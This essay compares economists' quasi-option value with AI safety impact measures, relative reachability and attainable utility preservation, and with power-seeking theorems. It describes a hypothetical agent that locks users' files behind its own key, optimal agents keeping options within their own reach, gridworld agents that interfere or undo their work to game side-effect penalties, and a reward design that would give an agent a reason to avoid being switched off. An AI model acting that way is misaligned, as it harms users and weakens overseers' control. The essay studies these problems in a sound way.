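# Economic option value compared with option preservation in AI impact measures and power-seeking theorems

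## What does keeping options open mean to an economist and to an AI researcher?

Keeping an option open means acting today so that another course of action stays available later. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of doing this when a choice can't be undone. They defined quasi-option value as the gain from being able to use later information, given that one has delayed an irreversible action. Researchers in AI safety, which studies harm that AI systems cause against their designers' intentions, approached options in two other ways. Some designed impact measures, which penalize an AI agent for changing the world more than a chosen baseline would. Others proved theorems about how often an agent that pursues its goal as well as possible will keep its own options open. All three groups reason about states, actions and irreversibility, so readers can easily mistake a result about one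 kind of option for a result about another.

### A canyon and a shared drive

In the 1950s and 1960s private utilities, a public power supplier and the US Department of the Interior competed to build another dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River. Two of the rival plans would each have created a reservoir more than 50 miles long, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* that in 1967 the US Supreme Court told the licensing commission to consider whether any dam there served the public interest.

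A region that decides not to dam a canyon this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot get the canyon back once it is flooded. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, gave this asymmetry as one of his reasons for giving preservation more weight in cost-benefit studies.

A comparable case in AI is a software agent whose user wants more free space on a shared drive. The agent can move old files to an archive, where anyone can fetch them. It can also delete them or replace them with short summaries. Or it can compress them into a locked bundle to which only the agent holds the key, so the files still exist but their owner cannot open them. If the agent's score counts only free gigabytes, the score gives it no reason to prefer the archive.

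### States, actions and rewards

AI researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as "canyon intact" or "canyon flooded". An action is something the agent can do in a state, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is a rule for choosing what the agent does in each state.

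Expected value and discounting turn a stream of rewards into a single number. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, an even chance of 100 or 20 has an expected value of 60. Discounting shrinks rewards that come later. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) used a central rate of 9 percent a year in their study of Hells Canyon, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. At that rate, a dollar twenty years away counts for about 18 cents today. AI researchers use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay.

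The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on. It satisfies a recursive equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the agent picks the action that makes the sum largest.

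Suppose an intact canyon earns 5 a year, a flooded one earns 6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A canyon that stays flooded forever is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60, and one that stays intact forever is worth 50. Starting from the intact canyon, the best policy is to flood it at once, for a value of 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59. This calculation includes no penalty for losing the canyon permanently. When rewards are known and never change, irreversibility by itself does not reduce the value an optimal agent can achieve. It starts to matter if the rewards will change, if the decision-maker does not yet know them, or if the designer specified the wrong ones.

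Resource economists use nearly the same model with different terms. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) writes "control" for action and "plan" for policy, and his decision-maker also maximises discounted expected payoffs. But his state includes both the condition of the resource and the decision-maker's beliefs about uncertain matters, such as what the resource is worth, which change as signals arrive. A plain Markov decision process has a fixed reward function and no beliefs in its state, so the agent has nothing to learn about what is good. A modeller can add beliefs to the state, but they are not included by default.

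An action is irreversible if it makes some earlier state unreachable. Graham-Tomasi also defines a stronger condition, a perfectly irreversible position, in which no available control changes where the system goes next. The flooded canyon in the example is irreversible in both senses. Deleting one file is irreversible only in the weaker sense, since the agent can still do many other things.

How finely one describes the states also matters. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a cleared primary forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Whether the clearing was irreversible depends on whether the two forests count as the same state.

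### When the rewards change or are not yet known

In the Hells Canyon study, the rewards change over time. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti argued that new technology would keep lowering the cost of other sources of power, reducing the savings from a dam, while growing population and income would raise the value of wild country. A conventional study would have favoured the dam, comparing its benefit of $2.9 million a year with roughly $0.9 million from angling and hunting. With both trends included, the canyon had to provide only about $80,000 in benefits in its first year to match the dam.

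The $0.9 million estimate is rough because it comes from assumed values per visitor-day, such as $5 for an angler and $25 for a big-game hunter, rather than systematic demand studies. But under the central assumptions, preserving the canyon would still be the better choice even if the estimate were ten times too high. The calculation doesn't involve learning, though. All the forecasts are available from the start, so irreversibility matters only because the best use of the canyon will shift toward preservation and development can't be undone.

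When the future is uncertain, economists speak of "option value", a phrase they have used for different things. The older usage goes back to Weisbrod (1964), who argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that society may do well to subsidise some goods that no private firm can supply at a profit. One of his examples, which Reiling and Anderson (1980) retell in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, is a privately owned park with a unique resource, like the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner might not cover the costs even by charging each visitor the most they would pay, and would then close the park. Yet people who are not visiting now, including some who never will, would pay something to keep the possibility of a visit, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod thought this demand mattered most where people buy rarely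 and unpredictably, and where restarting production after a closure is very expensive.

Later economists treated this as insurance and tied it to risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. If a person has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to visit the park, and a visit would be worth $100 to them beyond the entrance fee, their expected benefit is $10. If they would pay $12 now for guaranteed access, the extra $2 is option value in the older sense.

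The extra can also be negative. If this person would stay at home in exactly those years when money is short, a fixed payment is hardest to afford when they get nothing for it, and they may offer only $8. Economists argued over the sign for a decade. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that it was never negative, Schmalensee concluded in 1972 that it could be positive or negative, and Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, set out to reconcile the two.

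Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, shifted the discussion from insurance to learning. They considered a planner deciding whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent, and the planner will later know more about what the wild land is worth. Even a risk-neutral planner, who is indifferent between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $100, has a reason to wait, because the later knowledge can't change the decision once the land is developed.

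That gain is quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, contrasts it with the older concept of option value, which is static, depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value concerns decisions over time, doesn't require risk aversion and is never negative, because a planner who receives information can always ignore it and follow the original plan.

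Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculate the value of keeping an option open in a partly hypothetical case. A perennial form of teosinte, a wild relative of corn, grows in a remote mountain region of the Mexican state of Jalisco and resists several major corn viruses. Clearing the tract where it grows to plant a modern hybrid would have wiped it out before anyone could study it. In their example, the expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the tract and about $0.76 billion from preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn more before deciding is worth about $0.33 billion, so developing now makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

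Fisher, like many others, writes "option value" for quasi-option value, so the term alone does not show which concept an economist means. Quasi-option value is the relevant concept for the comparison with AI, because Weisbrod's concept, as later economists developed it, depends on a person's attitude to risk. Neither the impact measures nor the power-seeking theorems depend on an agent's aversion to risk.

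### When the goal is wrong, or could be anything

AI researchers began with the possibility that the reward function is mistaken. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem of negative side effects with a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a fine for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every accident in advance. A reward for only one aspect of the world leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

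Amodei and colleagues thought a general remedy for side effects was worth seeking, for two reasons. Side effects tend to be bad, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. They are also similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

The obvious remedy, penalising change, quickly runs into problems. A penalty on any distance from the starting state would make the robot resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other people. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, but stopping is not always passive, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing.

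Later impact measures are based on what the agent can still do. Relative reachability penalises the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In both, the designer keeps options open in order to prevent lasting damage, and treats lost options as a sign of that damage.

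Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that one party's actions impose on others. They also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward function, with a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. This proposal comes closest to the economists' planner, but the planner also expects to learn more, and an uncertain agent may not.

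The power-seeking theorems describe what optimal agents tend to do across a wide range of goals, regardless of what the designer wants. They show that, in environments with a certain structure, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep more options within its own reach. An economist who computes a quasi-option value is advising someone to count the gain from waiting, whereas these theorems only predict behaviour, which may be unwelcome to everyone except the agent.

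### Four questions for any measure of options

When comparing measures of options, it helps to ask whose options each measure counts, how it weights them, what anyone expects to learn while they stay open, and what someone gives up to keep them open.

The park and the shared drive show why it matters first whose options are being counted. An owner who closes an unprofitable park improves his own position but takes away the option to visit from everyone who might have come. The agent that holds the only key to the locked files has kept all of its own options and removed those of its users. A measure based only on what the agent can reach would show little wrong.

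Choices can be compared without weighting the options they leave open only in easy cases. Graham-Tomasi calls one choice more options-preserving than another if everything the decision-maker could do after the second is still possible after the first. This definition cannot rank two choices that each open something the other closes, such as building a reservoir for flat-water boating and keeping the wild gorge it would flood. Ranking those requires deciding how much each option counts, which economists measure in money or utility. Simply counting options can mislead badly. Amodei and colleagues note that a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit to an agent's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how far the agent's own actions determine which future states occur.

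The size of quasi-option value depends on learning. According to the OECD chapter, delay adds no quasi-option value if it cannot reduce ignorance. In the corn example, the knowledge comes from botanical research, which goes on whether or not the planner acts. For the shared drive, it might come from a colleague who returns on Monday and knows which files matter. The colleague's knowledge is useful to an agent with a fixed reward function only if it helps the agent free more space.

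Keeping options open also means giving something up. Delaying the dam by a year forgoes a year of its electricity, and an agent that never deletes anything may leave the drive full. Sometimes keeping one option open closes another. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a government that delays keeps its money uncommitted while the planet continues to warm, and the warming may be irreversible too.

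## How do economists value waiting before an irreversible decision?

Waiting has drawbacks, so a planner needs to know when it is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher offered a method for deciding this in 1974, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Michael Hanemann later recast the method to make it easy to compare a planner who expects to learn with one who does not. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) splits the gain from waiting into what the planner gains by learning and what the planner gains merely by being free to act later.

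### Two periods and three values of waiting

In period 1, a planner either leaves an ecosystem alone (x₁ = 0) or alters it (x₁ = 1). A planner who leaves it alone has the same choice again in period 2, but altering it is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Between the two periods, the planner learns some fact θ that affects the payoffs, such as what the ecosystem is worth or whether the project will succeed. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where u₂ is already discounted to the present.

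The value of leaving the ecosystem alone in period 1 depends on what the planner expects to know and do in period 2. Traeger distinguishes three cases, in which E stands for the expected value over θ:

- Preserving with learning: Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]
- Preserving without learning, but free to act later: Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]
- Now or never: Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ u₂(0, 0, θ) ]

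Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) differ only in the order of E and max. With learning, the planner sees θ and then picks the better action, so the formula averages over the best choice for each θ. Without learning, the planner has to pick the same action for all values of θ. Vˡ(0) can't be smaller than Vᵖ(0), since the planner can always ignore θ. Vᵖ(0) can't be smaller than Vⁿ(0), since a planner who is allowed to act later doesn't have to.

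Altering the ecosystem at once has the same value in all three cases, V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], since it leaves nothing to decide. Traeger then defines three differences:

- Quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)
- Simple option value: SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)
- Net present value: NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

A conventional cost-benefit study computes net present value (NPV), which compares doing the project today with never doing it. But a planner who can wait and learn should compare V(1) with Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both shows that the planner should act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

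The founding papers dealt with all-or-nothing decisions. Henry assumed that partial development of a site was impossible. Arrow and Fisher allowed it but made benefits proportional to the area, so developing either all of the site or none of it was best. In such cases, the prospect of learning raises the value of preserving but not the value of developing, so it can change the first decision from "develop" to "wait" but never the reverse. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, calls this the irreversibility effect.

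### A valley worth 4 or nothing

Suppose the project is a development in a valley, with the numbers from Traeger's second example. It costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal odds. An untouched valley returns 0. Postponing the project to period 2 multiplies both its cost and its returns by a discount factor β, but by then the planner knows whether the returns will be 4 or 0.

Developing now has an expected value of −1 + ½ · 4 = 1, and never developing has a value of 0. The project's net present value is therefore 1, and a planner relying on a conventional study would favour it. A planner who waits without learning will still develop in period 2, because the expected value is still 1 then, so waiting without learning is worth β today. A planner who waits and learns develops only if the returns are 4, which gives an even chance of a net gain of 3, worth 3β/2 today.

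| | Formula | β = 0.9 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now, V(1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait without learning, Vᵖ(0) | β | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wait and learn, Vˡ(0) | 3β/2 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Simple option value | β | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Quasi-option value | β/2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Waiting is better if 3β/2 is greater than 1, or β is greater than 2/3. Comparing the gain from learning with the loss from delay gives the same threshold. Learning saves the planner a wasted outlay of 1 in half of all cases, which is worth β/2 today. Delay reduces the value of a project worth 1 to β, a loss of 1 − β. The gain and loss are equal at β = 2/3. At the 9 percent rate from the Hells Canyon study, the planner should wait for an answer that is due in four years but not for one that is due in five.

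The example also shows why the rule needs simple option value. Quasi-option value is never more than one half, so it never exceeds the net present value of 1. A planner who compared only those two numbers would always develop at once, and at β = 0.9 would lose 0.35 as a result. A planner who turns the project down today loses only part of the net present value, because most of it is still available tomorrow, and simple option value accounts for this.

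### A correction for planners who ignore learning

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, meant for a decision-maker who relies on today's expectations and ignores that better information is coming. They explain why it is a mistake to treat it as an extra benefit of preservation, to be added to benefits such as angling and scenery.

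At β = 0.9, such a planner values developing now at 1 and postponing at 0.90, so it develops. Subtracting the quasi-option value of 0.45 lowers the value of developing now to 0.55, and the planner correctly waits. A planner who already models learning values postponing at 1.35 and waits without this adjustment.

If that second planner also adds a bonus for waiting, the planner counts the value of learning twice. At β = 0.6, waiting and learning is worth 0.90, so developing now is right. Adding 0.30 for quasi-option value would raise the value of waiting to 1.20 and lead the planner to postpone the project by mistake. Mäler similarly argues that a subsidy equal to the value of the coming information would correct the choice of a decision-maker who ignores that information, but distort the choice of one who already accounts for it.

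A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the disagreement came from confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. At β = 0.6, the net benefit of waiting in the valley is −0.10, although quasi-option value is 0.30. Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a study, because it emerges only from an analysis that already represents what the planner may learn and do. Arrow and Fisher had claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefits weighed against a project's costs, not that it rules the project out.

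A large quasi-option value is not by itself a reason to wait. In their later paper on wild corn, Fisher and Hanemann point out that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. It measures what learning is worth to a planner who has already decided to wait. The prospect of learning can be worth less to a planner who can still choose either to wait or to develop. At β = 0.6 it is worth nothing to this planner, who develops at once with or without it. At β = 0.9 it is worth 0.35, the difference between waiting for 1.35 and developing for 1.

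### The investor's version

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar idea from finance, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory is in much the same position as the holder of a call option, who has the right, but no obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. Their firm asks how much more it can earn by choosing between now and later, with learning, than by choosing between now and never:

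DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

In the valley example at β = 0.9, the firm can get 1.35 by waiting and 1 if it must decide now or never, so Dixit-Pindyck option value is 0.35. Quasi-option value is 0.45. At β = 0.6, the firm would develop at once whether or not it could wait, so Dixit-Pindyck option value is zero, but quasi-option value is still 0.30.

In a 1997 working paper, published in 2000, Fisher nevertheless argued that the two concepts are formally equivalent. He did so partly so that environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options. He matched the models term by term, but the match depends on two steps. First, he replaced Vⁿ(0) with Vᵖ(0). Dixit and Pindyck's firm does nothing if it turns down a now-or-never project, whereas Fisher's planner could still develop later, based on present expectations. Second, he subtracted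 one maximum from the other and cancelled their common terms, which works only if waiting is the better choice in both maxima.

The cancellation can fail, as it does in the valley example. Without learning, waiting is worth only 0.90 at β = 0.9, so the planner would develop now and get 1. Even with Fisher's substitution, the difference between the maxima is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, not the quasi-option value of 0.45.

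Mensink and Requate replied in 2005 that the values are not equivalent. In Traeger's account, they showed that Dixit-Pindyck option value equals quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", Vᵖ(0) − V(1). This is what the planner gains or loses by doing the project later instead of now when there is nothing to learn. In the valley it is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, which accounts for the gap between 0.45 and 0.35. Traeger adds that their formula assumes waiting is best with learning and acting is best in the now-or-never case. He gives a general version:

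DPOV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vˡ(0) − V(1), 0}

The last term keeps the Dixit-Pindyck value at zero when waiting would be a mistake. The two concepts sometimes coincide. If the valley's good outcome is worth 2 instead of 4, both net present value and simple option value are zero, and each measure of option value equals β/2.

Fisher was right that information and flexibility depend on each other, but postponing can bring a gain even when no information is coming, which he denied. The owner of a young forest, for example, gains by postponing the felling because the trees are still growing. Dixit-Pindyck option value includes that gain, unlike quasi-option value.

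Both approaches lead to the same decision when used correctly. Traeger finds the Dixit-Pindyck value more convenient as a decision rule, under which one waits if the value is positive and otherwise decides by net present value. Quasi-option value and simple option value take more work, but they separate the value of learning from the other reasons for delay.

### When only action brings the answer

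So far the planner has learned about the valley by waiting. Freeman, and independently Miller and Lad, pointed out in 1984 that some information comes only from development. If developing the valley is the only way to find out whether it will return 4 or 0, waiting is worth only 0.90 at β = 0.9, and the planner should develop now.

In Freeman's model, even the smallest development reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano (2010) explain in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* that leaving the whole site untouched is then never best. The planner develops either all of it or the smallest possible piece. For example, if a trial costing 0.05 settled the question in the valley, running the trial and postponing the rest of the development would be worth 1.30, compared with 1 for full development.

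Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted how often it applies. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But in most decisions where economists had used quasi-option value, the main uncertainty was about what development would destroy, and researchers can study that without developing the site, as with the wild corn. They also asked how much development it takes to learn something. If the first few hectares reveal most of what there is to know, the argument supports little more than a small trial.

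Attanasi and Montesano let the chance of learning rise with the amount developed. A planner learns little about whether a species will die out by felling a few trees, but more by felling a large part of the forest. The planner may also receive information from elsewhere. They define a "testing value", the additional gain from being able to learn through development, and find that it often makes partial development the best choice. Without the opportunity to test, proportional costs and benefits lead the planner to develop everything or nothing. Surprisingly, the opportunity to test can therefore increase preservation, because a planner who would otherwise have cleared the entire site may clear only some of it.

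Economists have had the same disagreement about artificial intelligence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may learn very little just by waiting. He was responding to proposals such as the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his model, people discover a harm by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted the technology.

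Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 35 percent chance that it also causes damage of 3, and the second period has a discount factor of 0.9. The expected return in one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner can then withdraw it if it is, or keep it and gain another 1 if it is not, which has a 65 percent chance. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.535, so the planner should adopt at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

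That calculation assumes the planner can withdraw the technology. If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't undo what people have already adopted after discovering the harm. With the same numbers, the best first step is to adopt at about 46 percent of full scale, which gives a fair chance of exposing the harm while limiting irreversible damage. If no harm appears, the planner moves to full adoption in the second period. So a moderately pessimistic planner may want to start even when adoption is irreversible, if starting is the only way to learn.

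Gans's result depends on harms showing up soon after people begin using the technology. If a harm takes ten years to surface, rapid adoption exposes people to it without giving early warning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models a firm that learns both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only once the technology has been in wide use for a while. The firm can't scale back down, and it either cares less than society about the harms or gains more than society from success.

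In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. They show that society gets the best worst-case outcome when the regulator caps the scale of the technology and adjusts the cap as information arrives. Society does not lose if the firm stays below the cap, because the firm is always at least as eager to expand as society would be, so when it holds back, it has a reason that society shares. The cap follows the path society would choose with the regulator's information. That path already includes the value of waiting, so the regulator does not add a separate allowance for caution.

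A firm deciding whether to install AI faces a smaller version of this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, waiting, and running a pilot. The technology will improve by an uncertain amount, and the firm cannot recover the cost of deployment. A firm that deploys early gets only part of the later improvement, because it has built its systems around today's models. A pilot earns nothing directly but makes the firm better at using later technology.

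In one of his cases, deployment costs 2, the pilot costs 0.12, and the technology's level is 1 today, with an expected future level of 1.8. If an early deployment captures 20 percent of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and the pilot is worth 0.117. If it captures 80 percent, deploying now is worth 0.358, more than either alternative. More uncertainty about the future technology, with the same average, raises the value of waiting and of the pilot but not of immediate deployment, because a firm that hasn't committed can decline to deploy if the technology improves too little.

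Tewari, who works at an investment firm specialising in AI, chose illustrative numbers rather than estimating them from data. His pilot also differs from Freeman's small development because it builds skill by an amount the firm knows in advance and gives no information about whether the technology will be good. The firm learns that by waiting. So quasi-option value explains why the firm commits late, but piloting early is an ordinary investment in the firm's own abilities.

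### When both courses close something off

In the valley, only development is irreversible. In climate policy, a government may be unable to recover the money it spends on equipment if it acts, or to reverse the added warming if it delays. Kolstad, and separately Ulph and Ulph, examined the conflict between these two risks in the 1990s. Attanasi and Montesano list Ulph and Ulph among the economists who showed that the prospect of learning does not always favour preservation.

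A small example shows how the two irreversibilities can favor opposite choices. Suppose cutting emissions costs 4, and warming has an even chance of being severe. If it is severe, cuts made now prevent damage of 10 and cuts made later prevent 8. If it is mild, cuts prevent no damage. Without discounting, cutting now is worth ½ · 10 − 4 = 1. If the government will learn nothing more, cutting later is worth ½ · 8 − 4 = 0, so it should cut now.

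A government that will learn whether warming is severe can wait and make the cuts only if it is, which is worth ½ · (8 − 4) = 2. Here, expecting better information leads to less environmental protection today. But if later cuts would prevent only 4 of the damage, waiting is worth nothing and the government should act now. Waiting saves the sunk cost of 4 in half of all cases, and in the other half it allows some damage that early cuts would have prevented. The better choice depends on whether the saving or the extra damage is larger, and neither uncertainty nor irreversibility determines that.

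### Epstein's condition

Many decisions are about how much to develop, not whether to develop. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing case need changing once intermediate levels are possible. Larry Epstein had given a condition in 1980 under which better information leads to less development in the first period. In Mäler's presentation, it begins with the best expected value the planner can reach after developing an amount x₁, given beliefs ξ about the unknown facts:

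J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σ ξᵢ · U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

Here ξᵢ is the probability the planner assigns to possibility zᵢ when choosing x₂, and U is total welfare. The slope ∂J/∂x₁ is the value of slightly more development today, given those beliefs. Better information spreads the planner's later beliefs further apart without changing their average. Epstein assumed J is concave in x₁, meaning each additional unit of development adds less than the one before. If the slope is concave in the beliefs, spreading the beliefs lowers its average, and the planner should develop less or the same amount. If the slope is convex in the beliefs, the planner should develop more or the same amount.

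Suppose a planner can develop one more hectare today or wait. Next period, development will be worth either 2 or −2 compared with leaving the hectare wild, with equal odds. If the planner will learn which before deciding again, developing today adds nothing to next period's value in the good case, since the planner could develop then, and causes a loss of 2 in the bad case. The average effect is −1, compared with 0 for a planner who will not learn. The prospect of learning makes developing today less attractive, so the irreversibility effect holds. Mäler shows that it holds generally if development is irreversible, benefits in the two periods add up, and each additional hectare brings less benefit than the one before.

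The result can change if the planner can restore the hectare for a cost of 1. With the same odds, a planner who will learn expects −0.5 instead of −1, because restoration limits the loss in the bad case. That is still worse than 0, so learning favours caution. If the hectare will instead be worth either 0 or −4, a planner who will not learn expects −2 without restoration, and so would restore it in any case, at a cost of 1. A planner who will learn restores it only half the time, at an expected cost of 0.5. In this case, better information makes developing the hectare today more attractive.

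Mäler concludes that, when restoration costs a fixed amount per unit, there is no general rule for whether more information should lead to more or less development. He suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate change calls for deeper emission cuts now. He obtains a more definite answer for a planner who doesn't know whether a change will be irreversible. If benefits add up across periods as before, the best amount of development lies between the best amounts for a reversible change and an irreversible one, and it falls as the chance of irreversibility rises.

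## How do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation work?

The economists' planner knows what each outcome is worth, or hopes to find out in time. The designer of an AI agent may have left something out of the reward function, and may notice only after the agent has destroyed it. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both try to limit this damage by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

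task reward − λ · d(s; b)

Here s is the state the agent has just reached, and b is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d measures how much they differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to show why a penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the gain from the shorter path, while the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

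Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that a bad choice of either gives the agent a reason to misbehave. They built gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, to show each kind of misbehaviour.

### The sushi, the vase and the open door

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again. An agent penalized for this can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

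The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting the customer eat it. This baseline causes a different problem in the Vase gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every later step. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

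*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a revised version of their paper. The baseline compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

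On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the agent's latest action is a different one, and the vase would have broken without that action too. An inaction rollout fixes this. A model of the environment predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting from the present state and from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two predictions. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues took a discounted average over all later steps.

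A year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) described a case that rollouts do not solve. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Because the broken vase is now the default outcome, leaving the door open adds no further penalty. An inaction baseline that runs from the start, when the door was shut, does give the agent a reason to close it, so they recommended going back to that baseline.

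Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest distinguishing useful offsetting from the unwanted kind by whether it undoes a means to the task or the task's purpose. The agent opened the door only to complete its task, so it can close it again, but it should not break the vase it was meant to save from the conveyor belt. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. One could keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done, so that it would lose the reward if it broke the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough for this may also outweigh the penalty for real damage, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal model to work out which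 changes follow from completing the task, but leave open how to do this for tasks without a definite goal.

All the inaction baselines also depend on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would be worse, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in their first paper. The designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but would then need a new default for each kind of task.

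### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

Once the designer has a baseline, the penalty needs a measure of distance from it. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, which describes how easily the agent can get from one state x to another state y:

Reach(x → y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

Here π is a policy the agent could follow, N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the expected value. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability that the agent can get there at all. The maximum is taken over the agent's policies, so the result describes only the agent's own abilities.

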